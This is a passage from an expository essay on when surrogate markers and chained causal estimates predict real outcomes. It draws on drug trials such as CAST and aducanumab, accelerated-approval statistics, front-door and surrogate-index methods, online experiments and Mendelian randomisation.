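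The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the inference, and its investigators checked the first link by giving each patient the drugs before randomisation. Only patients who tolerated a drug and lost at least 80% of their extra beats could continue, according to the summary *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) reports that 1,727 of the first 2,309 recruits qualified. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

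The investigators stopped encainide and flecainide early, after an average of ten months, because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals, which break down as follows:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
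| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The drugs caused about 5 extra deaths for every 100 patients. The third drug, moricizine, went on to a second trial. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it. The investigators stopped that trial early too.

The chain failed on two of the four questions. Its second link, from extra beats to sudden death, was only an association. A badly damaged heart may cause both, in which case suppressing the beats would not remove the danger. That could explain why the drugs didn't help, but not why they killed people, so they must also have had a harmful direct effect. Most of the additional deaths came from irregular heartbeat, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

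This trial randomised only patients whose extra beats the drug had suppressed, so it is a poor match for the example Chen and colleagues invented, in which a drug upsets the heart rhythm of the patients who most need a normal one.

At the time, the investigators could not explain the harm. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes it to heart muscle that was scarred or still short of blood. Many of the patients probably had such muscle, because only 19% had had a narrowed artery reopened and another 19% had had bypass surgery.

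The *Preliminary report* left open whether the trial's result applied to other patients, but guidelines later extended the warning to people with several other heart conditions. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* calls this an error because nobody had data on those patients. The objection is fair, though a lack of data on harm doesn't show that the drug is safe for them.

### Oestrogen and the heart

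Oestrogen improves the balance of fats in the blood, and people with a better balance have less heart disease. Many doctors therefore expected hormone treatment after the menopause to prevent deaths from heart disease. This prediction was false. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* (Auker-Howlett and Wilde, 2019) describes how the philosopher Miriam Solomon uses the case to argue that reasoning from mechanisms is unreliable.

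One trial that tested the chain, the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study, gave 2,763 women who already had heart disease either oestrogen plus a second hormone or a placebo. The treatment improved their blood fats as expected. Over about four years, 172 women on hormones had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 176 on placebo.

Both groups were almost the same size, so the predicted benefit was missing even though the first link held. Other drugs that improve blood fats do prevent heart attacks, so the most likely explanation is a direct effect of the hormone. For example, oestrogen tablets also make blood clot more readily, which can't be seen by measuring blood fats. Solomon similarly argues that the evidence about blood fats was strong but knowledge of the hormone's other effects was incomplete, and that a tidy linear account made the gaps easy to overlook.

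### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid plaque, a protein deposit found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Brain scans clearly showed this effect. It was much less certain whether removing plaque slows the loss of memory and thinking, because evidence that plaque occurs with the disease does not show that clearing it helps someone who is already ill.

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 2021 because it reduced plaque. According to *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, later results showed no effect on patients, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

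Before the approval, Biogen, the drug's manufacturer, had stopped two large trials early because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. When the company analysed the fuller data, patients on the high dose declined more slowly than those on placebo in one trial but not in the other. The FDA required a further trial to settle whether the drug slowed decline. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended that trial before it produced a result, saying that its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

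The drug reduced plaque in both trials, but only one of them found a benefit. This is a reason to doubt that a given reduction in plaque reliably helps patients, though nobody has shown that the chain's conclusion is false.

### Lowering blood pressure

Drugs that lower blood pressure are the best-documented success. People with high blood pressure have more strokes and heart attacks, so researchers inferred that lowering it would prevent them.

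*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* quotes a summary of 123 trials with 613,815 participants. The more a treatment lowered systolic blood pressure, the more it reduced strokes, heart failure, major cardiovascular events as a whole and deaths from any cause. This proportional relationship is better evidence for the chain than any one trial with a good result, since a drug might prevent strokes for reasons unrelated to blood pressure. Because these trials measured Y, the reversal that Yin and colleagues could not rule out from the links alone is unlikely here.

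That evidence covers the drugs in those trials. The benefit for particular diseases also depended on the class of drug, so some classes also have direct effects that don't go through blood pressure. DeMets and colleagues regard blood pressure as a validated surrogate for drugs of this kind, but they warn that a surrogate can fail for another class, or even for another drug in the same class. Extending the menu chain from blood pressure to strokes would be a bigger step still, because it would apply evidence about drugs to food.

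### Empagliflozin: a right answer by another route

The FDA approved empagliflozin (sold as Jardiance) in 2014 because it lowered blood glucose in people with type 2 diabetes. High glucose is associated with heart disease, so one might have predicted that the drug would also prevent deaths from heart disease.

Empagliflozin reduced cardiovascular deaths in a trial of 7,020 people with type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease, who took either the drug or a placebo in addition to their usual care. After about three years, 3.7% of those on the drug had died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% of those on placebo.

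Empagliflozin probably did not reduce cardiovascular deaths mainly by lowering glucose. Doctors could adjust patients' other diabetes drugs in both groups, so the difference in glucose was modest and shrank over time. In earlier trials, other drugs had lowered glucose further but had not reliably reduced cardiovascular deaths. The benefit also appeared within months, sooner than one would expect if the drug worked by slowing damage to the arteries. Later trials found that empagliflozin reduces hospital admissions among people with heart failure, even those without diabetes.

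Much as in the heartbeat trial, the drug improved M and a large direct effect determined what happened to Y, but this time the direct effect was beneficial. Anyone who judged chained estimates only by whether their conclusions were right would count empagliflozin as a success, and might then expect any drug that lowers glucose to reduce deaths.

### Predicting a patient's outcome and predicting a treatment's effect

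Much of the trouble comes from confusing two properties of a marker. A marker has *patient-level surrogacy* if it predicts which patients will do well, and *trial-level surrogacy* if a treatment's effect on the marker predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome. A marker can have the first without the second.

Some patients with breast cancer take drugs before surgery, and in some of them the surgeon then finds no cancer left. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) reviews a pooled analysis of 12 randomised trials of this approach, with 11,955 patients. Those with no cancer left relapsed, progressed or died at less than half the rate of the others (a ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, drugs that cleared the cancer from more patients were hardly any more likely to prevent relapses.

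Buyse and colleagues give three explanations. The first is direct effects. The second is confounding, because a patient with a mild cancer is more likely to have none left at surgery and also more likely to survive, whatever the drug does. The third is that doctors see the marker and act on it.

Suppose a new drug clears the cancer in 40% of patients and an older one in 20%. Doctors give the patients whose cancer remains stronger treatment after surgery, which raises their chance of survival to that of the patients whose cancer cleared. Survival is then the same on both drugs, even if the new drug works entirely through clearance (M) and nothing confounds clearance and survival (Y). The two links hold only in a hospital where doctors don't change treatment in response to the test result.

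Automated searches for surrogates can make the same mistake. A common method fits a regression that predicts Y from many candidate markers, then uses the prediction as the endpoint. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, explain that the regression may give weight to a marker because it shares a cause with Y, or may select one that X doesn't change.

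### Trial-level correlation and the surrogate threshold effect

To measure trial-level surrogacy, researchers collect trials that recorded both M and Y, and estimate the treatment's effect on each. They then plot the effect on Y against the effect on M, with one point per trial, and fit a straight line. The *trial-level correlation* is the correlation between the two effects across trials. Its square, *R*², is the share of the variation in effects on Y that the line accounts for. An *R*² of 1 means that the line predicts the effect on Y exactly, and 0 means that it does not help predict it.

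*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) reports that agencies have no agreed minimum correlation. Germany's institute for assessing treatments counts a correlation of at least 0.85 as high, equivalent to an *R*² of at least 0.72.

The cancer results in this table come from the review by Buyse and colleagues, and the kidney result from Taylor and colleagues:

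| Patients | M | Y | Trials | Trial-level *R*² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | No cancer left at surgery | Survival without relapse or progression | 12 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Survival without the disease returning | Overall survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, earlier trials | Survival without progression | Overall survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
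| Advanced colorectal cancer, later trials | Survival without progression | Overall survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |
| Chronic kidney disease | Speed at which kidney function declines | Kidney failure or severe loss of function | 66 | 0.97 (0.82 to 1.00) |

The two colorectal results show that a good surrogate can stop being good when treatments change. In the earlier trials, patients whose cancer progressed had few other drug options. As more drugs became available, survival depended increasingly on what happened after progression.

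The *surrogate threshold effect* is the smallest effect on M from which one can predict, with a stated confidence, that the treatment benefits Y at all. Even a high *R*² doesn't provide this threshold.

Suppose earlier trials show that the benefit to Y is, on average, half the benefit to M, and that predictions for a new trial have a margin of 4 units either way. A drug that improves M by 6 has a predicted benefit to Y of 3, with a range from −1 to 7, so it might do harm. One that improves M by 10 has a predicted benefit of 5, with a range from 1 to 9. The lower end of the range reaches zero when M improves by 8, so 8 is the threshold. A weaker correlation widens the margin and raises the threshold. According to one estimate, a drug for advanced colorectal cancer had to cut the rate of progression or death by at least a fifth before anyone could predict that it would lengthen life.

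Doctors track kidney function by the rate at which the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute. On the line fitted to the kidney data, the logarithm of the rate of kidney failure falls by 0.35 for each unit a year by which a treatment slows the decline in filtration. A treatment that slows the decline by 0.75 units a year therefore multiplies the rate of kidney failure by e^(−0.35 × 0.75), or 0.77, a 23% reduction. For a treatment with no effect on M, the line predicts almost no effect on Y (−0.04 on the same logarithmic scale, with an interval that includes zero). A prediction clearly different from zero would suggest that treatments in the pool affected Y by some route other than M.

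Part of the agreement, however, comes from overlap between the definitions of the surrogate and the outcome. Surrogates tend to do best when they are already close to being the outcome. Kidney failure is by definition a very low filtration rate, and most of the trials counted a severe fall in kidney function as an outcome. Disease-free survival and overall survival also overlap, because death counts as an event in both.

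Unlike a chain, trial-level evidence does not require M to cause Y, and it allows for direct effects if they are in proportion to the effect on M. But it requires direct evidence about other treatments, ideally of the same kind and in similar patients. Taylor and colleagues note that LDL cholesterol predicts cardiovascular deaths well for statins but less well for fibrates, another class of drug that changes blood fats.

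### How many surrogates pass

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* cites estimates that 17% to 78% of trials have a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. Taylor and colleagues report that more than half of all drug approvals in the United States and Europe are based on surrogates.

In cancer, how well a surrogate endpoint predicts overall survival depends heavily on which surrogate is used. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* found 39 evaluations of surrogates for overall survival in colorectal cancer. The median *R*² was 0.92 for disease-free survival, 0.55 for progression-free survival and 0.33 for the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Only disease-free survival had consistently good evidence. For checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that release the immune system to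 attack tumours, DeMets and colleagues cite correlations of 0.57 for tumour shrinkage and 0.42 for progression-free survival. Squaring these gives *R*² values of about 0.32 and 0.18.

Choosing an M closer to Y doesn't always make it a reliable surrogate. *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* (2026) tested a breast cancer endpoint based on when the disease progresses a second time. Across 15 trials, *R*² was 0.51. In the nine trials with suitable data, the researchers then compared the results for this endpoint at first publication with the survival results from long-term follow-up. This comparison is closer to the situation of someone who has to decide early. *R*² fell to 0.31, and the interval for the correlation included zero.

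There is less evidence for chronic diseases other than cancer. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), a review led by Joshua Wallach, examined 37 markers that the FDA lists as acceptable main outcomes for trials in 32 such diseases. For 22 of the markers, the researchers found no meta-analysis of trials that compared effects on the marker with effects on any clinical outcome.

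The other 15 markers had 54 meta-analyses between them, covering 109 marker-outcome pairs. Of the 59 pairs with a reported correlation or *R*², only 10 ever reached the level that the German institute counts as high. Most of the markers therefore lack evidence rather than having been shown to fail. Jordan (2024), in *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints*, quotes Wallach as asking the FDA to summarise the evidence for each marker on its list, or to make clear where there is none.

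### What became of drugs approved on surrogates

The FDA's *accelerated approval* programme lets a drug for a serious disease reach patients if its effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit, so the programme amounts to a long-running test of chained predictions, mostly about cancer.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 approvals granted from 2013 to 2017, each for one use of one drug. After more than five years, 20 of them (43%) had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. Ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still awaiting a decision.

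The remaining 29 had become regular approvals, more than had shown a benefit. This can happen because the confirmatory trial may also use a surrogate. Of 48 conversions to regular approval over the whole decade, 19 were based on overall survival, 28 on progression or tumour shrinkage, and one was granted despite a negative trial. So a full approval does not prove that anyone has measured the effect of X on Y.

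Other counts are lower. In *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals*, Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad (2024) examined 392 accelerated and regular cancer approvals between 2006 and early 2023. Researchers later tested for an effect on survival in 147 of those granted on a surrogate, and found one in 38 (26%). Another 130 approvals had never had such a test. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* looked at 102 confirmatory trials and found longer survival in 34. Quality of life improved in 14 of the 35 that reported it.

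These percentages do not measure how often surrogates are wrong. A trial may be too small to detect a real gain in survival, and patients in the comparison group may take the drug once their cancer progresses, which narrows the difference in survival between the groups. Elbaz and colleagues also excluded from the 147 any drug that had been shown to lengthen survival by the time it was approved, and the surrogate was most likely to be right for those drugs. But they counted a drug as a success if any suitable trial was positive, even when others were not.

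The figures show that a good result on a surrogate leaves much uncertainty about the outcome it stands in for. These drugs had been through laboratory work and early trials, and a company had judged each one worth the expense of testing in patients. A chain assembled from two published papers has usually had no such screening, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

Results also vary widely around the average. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what 178,708 older Americans gained from getting 90 cancer treatments early through accelerated approval. Only 45% received a treatment that lengthens survival. Together the patients gained about 76,000 years of life, but three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of that total. Acting on surrogates can thus extend lives overall even if most of the treatments predicted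 to help add little survival. The extra cost to Medicare, the public insurer, was about $263,000 for each year of life gained, ranging from $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

### Do trials on surrogates report larger effects?

Trials that measure surrogate outcomes seem to give more favourable results. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* compared trials that supported FDA approvals based on surrogates with later trials of the same drugs, and found larger effects in the earlier trials. Only three of the later trials measured outcomes that matter to patients, and converting between different kinds of measurement adds uncertainty. The paper also cites a review of 324 cardiovascular trials, which found that trials with a surrogate as the main outcome were more likely to report a positive result.

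*Treatment effect bias in randomised controlled trials using surrogate outcomes* describes a better comparison, which matches 138 trials on surrogates with 132 on final outcomes, all from six leading journals, by patients, type of treatment, journal and year. The full analysis, published in 2013 with somewhat fewer trials, found that effects (measured as odds ratios) were 47% larger on average in the surrogate trials.

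A larger effect on M is not necessarily exaggerated. A tablet can lower blood pressure in nearly everyone who takes it, but strokes have many causes and most patients would not have had one anyway. A chained estimate accounts for this by multiplying the effect on M by the effect of M on Y, but readers miss it if they judge the size of the effect on Y from the effect on M alone.

Selection is harder to correct. If researchers run many small trials on surrogates and journals prefer striking results, the published estimate of the first link will be too large. The chained estimate will then be too large by the same factor, even if M carries the whole effect and the estimate of the second link is exact.

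## Estimates from observational and genetic data

For many questions, nobody will ever run a trial that randomises X and waits for Y. Researchers then estimate one or both links from records of what people did or from the genes they inherited. Some of these estimates have later agreed well with direct evidence, though often in easier tests than the drug tests in the previous section.

### Shared rides and tips

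In *The Paper of How*, Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024) applied the front-door formula to 95.7 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019. The formula uses a mediator to estimate the effect of X on Y when a hidden variable causes both. Passengers could pay a lower fare by authorising sharing, which meant they might ride with a stranger. Many drivers believed that this choice led to lower tips. Passengers tipped on 20.4% of ordinary rides but on only 8.7% of rides with sharing authorised. Frugality could explain some of this difference, because frugal people are more likely to choose the cheaper ride and less likely to tip on any ride, and the data do not record frugality.

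Here X is authorising a shared ride, M is actually sharing one, and Y is leaving a tip. About 30% of the passengers who authorised sharing rode alone because the app found nobody to match them with. Whether it found a match depended on who else was going the same way and how many drivers were free, not on how generous the passenger was. Matches are more common at some times and places, and passengers there may also tip differently. The researchers therefore compared rides between the same two districts in the same two-hour slot of the same day, and adjusted for the fare.

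| | Estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Naive comparison: tipping on authorised rides minus ordinary rides, same adjustments | −6.3 |
| First link: authorising → chance of sharing | +67.7 |
| Second link: sharing → chance of a tip | −1.15 |
| Front-door estimate: product of the links | −0.78 |

On these figures, about seven eighths of the naive gap reflects who chooses to share, not what sharing does to them.

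Estimating the second link requires comparing passengers who made the same choice about whether to authorise sharing. When the researchers left that choice out of the regression, the result was closer to the naive estimate than to the front-door one. Nobody shares a ride without authorising it, so the data lack one combination of authorising (X) and sharing (M). Javidian and Valtorta's proof required every combination to occur, but Bellemare and colleagues show that when only this one is missing, the formula still gives the average effect among people who authorised sharing, though not in the whole population.

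The assumption that X affects Y only through M is doubtful here. Passengers who authorised sharing but rode alone paid $9.36 on average, against $13.39 for an ordinary ride. Shorter trips may explain some of the difference, but these passengers also got a discount, and people often tip a percentage of the fare. Bellemare and colleagues argue that the fare is not a second mediator, because passengers see both prices before they choose. But if an experimenter made someone authorise sharing, that person would still pay the lower fare. Adjusting for the fare removes its effect on the tip, so the estimate of −0.78 describes the effect of authorising sharing at a given fare. Nobody has randomised who authorises sharing, so there is no direct evidence to compare this estimate with.

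A job-training programme did allow such a comparison. Glynn and Kashin (2018) used the front-door approach to estimate the programme's effect on earnings, with M recording whether people who signed up attended. According to Bellemare and colleagues, the result was close to the estimate from a randomised experiment, though not identical, and was more credible than an ordinary regression. Glynn and Kashin had said in advance that the front-door assumptions would not hold for job training. For example, people who attend may be more motivated than those who don't, and motivation also affects earnings. Their earlier study of early voting and turnout, which used an extension of the method, also came close to the experimental result. These two results are encouraging, but they are too few to show how large the error usually is.

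Bellemare and colleagues know of no published application in social science before their own. Even Pearl's smoking example may fail, since smoking could cause cancer by routes other than tar, and a hazardous workplace could cause both tar deposits and cancer. The method is most promising when people choose X but whether M follows is close to random. For example, a criminal record may lose an applicant a job only if a background check finds it, and background checks make mistakes. Most mediators, including salt intake, are not close to random in this way.

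Mao and Little (2025), in *Front-Door Reducibility*, argue that the front-door criterion applies more widely than it appears to, because many complicated diagrams reduce to it. They group several variables into one and apply the three front-door conditions to the groups. For example, if X affects Y through two mediators, neither mediator meets the conditions alone, because X also affects Y through the other, but the pair may meet them. Mao and Little prove that the front-door formula is valid for a diagram exactly when some grouping meets the conditions. They also give an algorithm that finds such a grouping whenever one exists, although the number of groupings to try can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

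Grouping can also change which effect the formula gives. In their opening example, X has to be grouped with a second cause, K, so the formula gives the effect of setting both together, not of setting X alone. But X can stay on its own in eleven of their twelve further examples. Other diagrams do not reduce at all, though some of them still have a more complicated formula.

The argument is about diagrams and uses no data. It helps someone who already has a believable diagram and wants a simpler formula. Credible cases are rare because it is hard to find a mediator unaffected by hidden causes, and the argument does not make that easier.

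### Forecasting nine years from six quarters

Economists often want to know a policy's effect on something that takes years to appear, such as lifetime earnings. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine an experiment that measured only short-term outcomes with a second dataset that records both short-term and long-term outcomes but not the treatment. The procedure has three steps:

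1. In the second dataset, fit a regression that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones and people's background characteristics.
2. Use the regression to predict a long-term outcome for each person in the experiment. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average in the treated group.

Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In other schools' records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a chance of finishing school that is 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a chance that is 1 percentage point higher. The chained estimate is that smaller classes raise the chance of finishing school by 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. Using several mediators instead of one makes it more plausible that together they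 carry the whole effect.

The method needs three assumptions. First, the treatment must be unconfounded in the experiment, which randomisation ensures. Second, among people with the same short-term outcomes and background, the treatment must carry no further information about the long-term outcome. Dawid and colleagues noted the same condition for any complete, unconfounded chain. Third, the short-term outcomes must predict the long-term one in the same way in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*.

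Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. Researchers had evaluated the programme with randomised trials in the late 1980s and followed the participants for nine years. The trial in Riverside had 5,445 participants. Athey and colleagues hid its long-term results and tried to forecast them, using 13,725 people from the trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the second dataset. They ignored who had received the training at those three sites. The outcomes were employment and quarterly earnings, averaged over all 36 quarters.

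| | Effect on employment (percentage points) | Effect on quarterly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate index from 1 quarter | 1.1 | $42 |
| Surrogate index from 3 quarters | 4.2 | $154 |
| Surrogate index from 6 quarters | 6.1 | $239 |
| Surrogate index from 12 quarters | 6.5 | $249 |
| Average effect in first 6 quarters, assumed to last | 11.7 | $327 |
| Actual effect over 36 quarters | 6.4 | $249 |

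After a year and a half, the surrogate index estimate was almost exactly right. Assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate nearly twice the true effect on employment, because the benefit faded.

This was an easier test than most chained estimates would face. The mediators were early values of the outcome, and the first six quarters are also part of the 36-quarter average. Going by the figures in the table, about 30% of the total effect on employment had happened by the end of the sixth quarter. The training programmes were also similar, although Riverside pushed people to take any job while the other sites put more weight on developing skills.

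The choice of six quarters also depended on hindsight. An analyst with only one quarter of data would have forecast about a sixth of the true effect and could not have told from those data how much was missing. Athey and colleagues checked the second assumption using the full nine years. Given six quarters of outcomes, knowing who had been treated added almost no information about long-term employment, but given only one quarter it added a great deal. They suggest that researchers build a public library of short-term measures that have predicted the results of several past experiments.

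The third assumption failed its test. In the long run, people in Riverside had employment about 1 percentage point lower and earnings about $74 a quarter lower than people elsewhere with the same early outcomes and background. The forecast was probably still accurate because the shortfall was the same for treated and untreated people, so it cancelled out when their averages were subtracted. A difference between Riverside and elsewhere in how strongly early employment predicts later employment would not have cancelled out.

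### Hundreds of online experiments

Online companies run enough experiments to check forecasts based on short-term data across many of them. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, analysed 200 Netflix experiments that compared 1,098 versions of the company's personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. They forecast a measure's 63-day average from its first 14 days, then compared the forecast with the actual result.

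The forecasts and the actual results reportedly led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the other reported figures imply at most 92.5%. About 79% of the actual results were not statistically significant, compared with 86.5% of the forecasts, so the two must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases. Agreement is also easy to achieve when most results are null, since a forecaster who always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time.

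The launch decisions are more informative. Of the versions Netflix would have launched based on the forecasts, 79% also had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. The forecasts identified 65% of the versions with a significant benefit. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company could make up for the missed versions by running 53% more experiments, which is feasible if each takes two weeks instead of two months. As in the job-training case, M was an early measurement of Y.

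Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities concluded at a workshop. Most thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run. Microsoft, for example, could not find one experiment in which a significant result became significant in the opposite direction. The specialists also suspected that published accounts exaggerate how often signs reverse, because reversals make better stories. But reversals do happen, particularly when a company changes the quality of what it shows people:

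- Facebook switched off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active.
- When Facebook sent people only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first. After a year they spent more.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group.

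A company that judged these changes by early activity would have kept the clickbait.

The workshop was more pessimistic about second links estimated from observational data. People with plenty of free time use a service heavily this week and will probably still use it heavily next year, so the association between early and later use overstates how much changing early use would change later use. The music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment that varied how many adverts listeners heard, and researchers tested a range of observational methods against the measured effects. Even with detailed controls, these methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign.

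A biased forecast can still help with decisions. Two organisations at the workshop found that forecasts from observational data usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-term results. Sigerson and colleagues caution that such checks often have little power to detect a failed assumption, because few companies have run many long experiments. Most participants preferred to learn the second link from past experiments where they could.

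### Genes as natural experiments

*Mendelian randomisation* uses inherited genetic variants in place of random assignment. A child receives one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random. People with a variant that raises cholesterol should therefore resemble people without it in diet, income and most other respects, and a later illness cannot change which variant they have. The variant is called the instrument, and the variable it shifts, here cholesterol, is called the exposure.

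Haycock, Burgess and colleagues (2016), in *Best (but oft-forgotten) practices*, give an example. A genetic variant raises cholesterol by 0.5 standard deviations and raises the logarithm of the odds of heart disease by 0.1. Each standard deviation of cholesterol must then raise the log odds by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, or about 22% higher odds. In the *two-sample* version, the 0.5 comes from one group of people and the 0.1 from another.

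One ratio gives one link. *Two-step* Mendelian randomisation estimates both links, using a different variant for each, and multiplies them. Let X be body weight, M cholesterol and Y heart disease, with the following invented figures:

| | Effect on exposure | Effect on outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A, for the first link | Weight +0.5 | Cholesterol +0.2 | 0.4 |
| Variant B, for the second link | Cholesterol +0.5 | Log odds of heart disease +0.1 | 0.2 |

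The product is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so each unit of weight raises the odds of heart disease by about 8% through cholesterol. *Challenges and novel approaches for investigating molecular mediation* (Richmond, Hemani and colleagues, 2016) points out that the two-step and two-sample designs can be combined, so X, M and Y need not all be measured in the same people.

Genetic data also allow a check that most chains lack. Because variant A affects weight, researchers can look up whether it is also associated with heart disease. If cholesterol carries the whole effect of weight, variant A should raise the log odds of heart disease by 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04. If it raises them by 0.10 instead, the total effect of weight is 0.10/0.5 = 0.2, and the chain through cholesterol accounts for only 40% of it. Because genetic data can provide both the total effect and the part that passes through a mediator, researchers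 mostly use the two-step method for mediation analysis.

Ordinary mediation analysis can give badly wrong estimates. Richmond and colleagues describe a study of smoking, lung cancer and chemical marks on DNA that smoking alters. Marks at one gene appeared to explain 32% of smoking's effect on lung cancer, and marks at another 31%. The two genes act through separate biological pathways, so the marks at both should together have explained about 63%, but they explained only 37%. The marks may simply reflect how much people smoke more accurately than their own reports do, without causing any cancer. Genetic variants that alter the marks directly can help researchers test whether the marks cause cancer.

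### What the genetic estimates assume

Like any instrument, a variant must affect the outcome only through its exposure. A variant that also affects the outcome by another route is *pleiotropic* and biases the ratio. The variant and the outcome must also have no common cause. Ancestry can be a common cause, since groups with different ancestors may differ both in their variants and in how they live.

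*A framework for the investigation of pleiotropy* (Bowden, Del Greco and colleagues, 2017) explains that the two-sample version also assumes the same linear model describes both samples. The effect of the variant on the exposure, and of each unit of exposure on the outcome, must therefore be the same in both. Researchers have tried to relax the assumption of linearity, with mixed results. Leading journals published findings from some of the new non-linear methods, and clinical guidelines adopted those findings, before other researchers discovered serious flaws and the original papers were retracted.

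*Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* (Carter, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) explains that the two-step product also requires that X not change how strongly M affects Y. In the paper's simulations, hidden confounders badly biased ordinary mediation analysis but not the genetic estimates. Pleiotropic variants for the mediator did bias the genetic estimates, as did variants with only a weak effect on their exposure. Results expressed as odds ratios were also biased, and using risk differences reduced this bias. Genetic methods also don't remove the covariance between the two links, which can make the product of their average effects wrong.

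Researchers can partly test for pleiotropy when they have many variants. If every variant affects the disease only through cholesterol, each should give roughly the same ratio, and researchers average the ratios, giving more weight to the precise ones. Ratios of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 would fit this assumption, while a fourth of 0.60 would suggest that its variant also affects the disease by another route. But if all the variants share the same other route, the ratios may agree and still be wrong. MR-Egger allows every variant to have a direct effect on the disease, as long as the size of that effect is unrelated to how strongly the variant changes cholesterol.

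The choice of variant causes a subtler error. Researchers usually choose the variant with the strongest association, which chance tends to have exaggerated. If a variant really raises cholesterol by 0.5 but the published figure is 0.6, the ratio falls from 0.2 to 0.17. The exaggerated figure is in the denominator, so it makes the link look weaker.

A variant's effect on the measured exposure may also be misleading. Haycock and colleagues discuss a variant that raises both the blood level of an antioxidant enzyme and the risk of heart disease. The blood level is probably higher because the variant leaves less of the enzyme in the artery wall, where it matters, so the result doesn't show that antioxidants harm the heart. Knowing the biology prevented that mistake here, but nobody knows the biology of most variants in such detail.

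### LDL and HDL cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle, including LDL and HDL. Heart disease is more common in people with more LDL cholesterol and less common in people with more HDL cholesterol. Based on these associations alone, a drug that lowers LDL and a drug that raises HDL look equally promising. In both cases, X is the drug, M is the cholesterol level and Y is heart disease.

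| Evidence | LDL | HDL |
|---|---|---|
| Observational studies | Higher levels go with more heart disease | Higher levels go with less heart disease |
| Genetic variants | Variants that lower it reduce heart disease | Variants that raise it generally make no difference |
| Treatments | Treatments that lower it reduce heart disease | Treatments that raise it have not reduced heart disease |

Someone who had looked at the genetic evidence first would have expected the HDL drugs to fail. The second link in the chain, from HDL to heart disease, was an association rather than a causal effect. High HDL is more common in people who are slim and active, and both traits may protect the heart regardless of HDL level.

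Drug trials and genetic studies are more convincing together than either is alone. An HDL drug might fail because a harmful direct effect cancelled a real benefit from HDL. A genetic study might find no benefit because the variants' effects are too small to detect, or because the body compensates for them during development. But both would miss a real benefit only by coincidence. Similarly, LDL-lowering variants and drugs are unlikely to share side effects, so their agreement is strong evidence that LDL itself causes heart disease.

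Genetic evidence of this kind supports the second link, but it doesn't establish whether a particular drug has direct effects. The estimated effect size may not apply to a drug trial either, because a genetic variant changes cholesterol for life and a trial lasts a few years.

Haycock and colleagues say that genetic results generally agree with those of randomised trials. They support this with well-known examples such as cholesterol. Such examples are weaker evidence than a count of how often the two agree across all the cases researchers could compare.

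### When chaining becomes cheap

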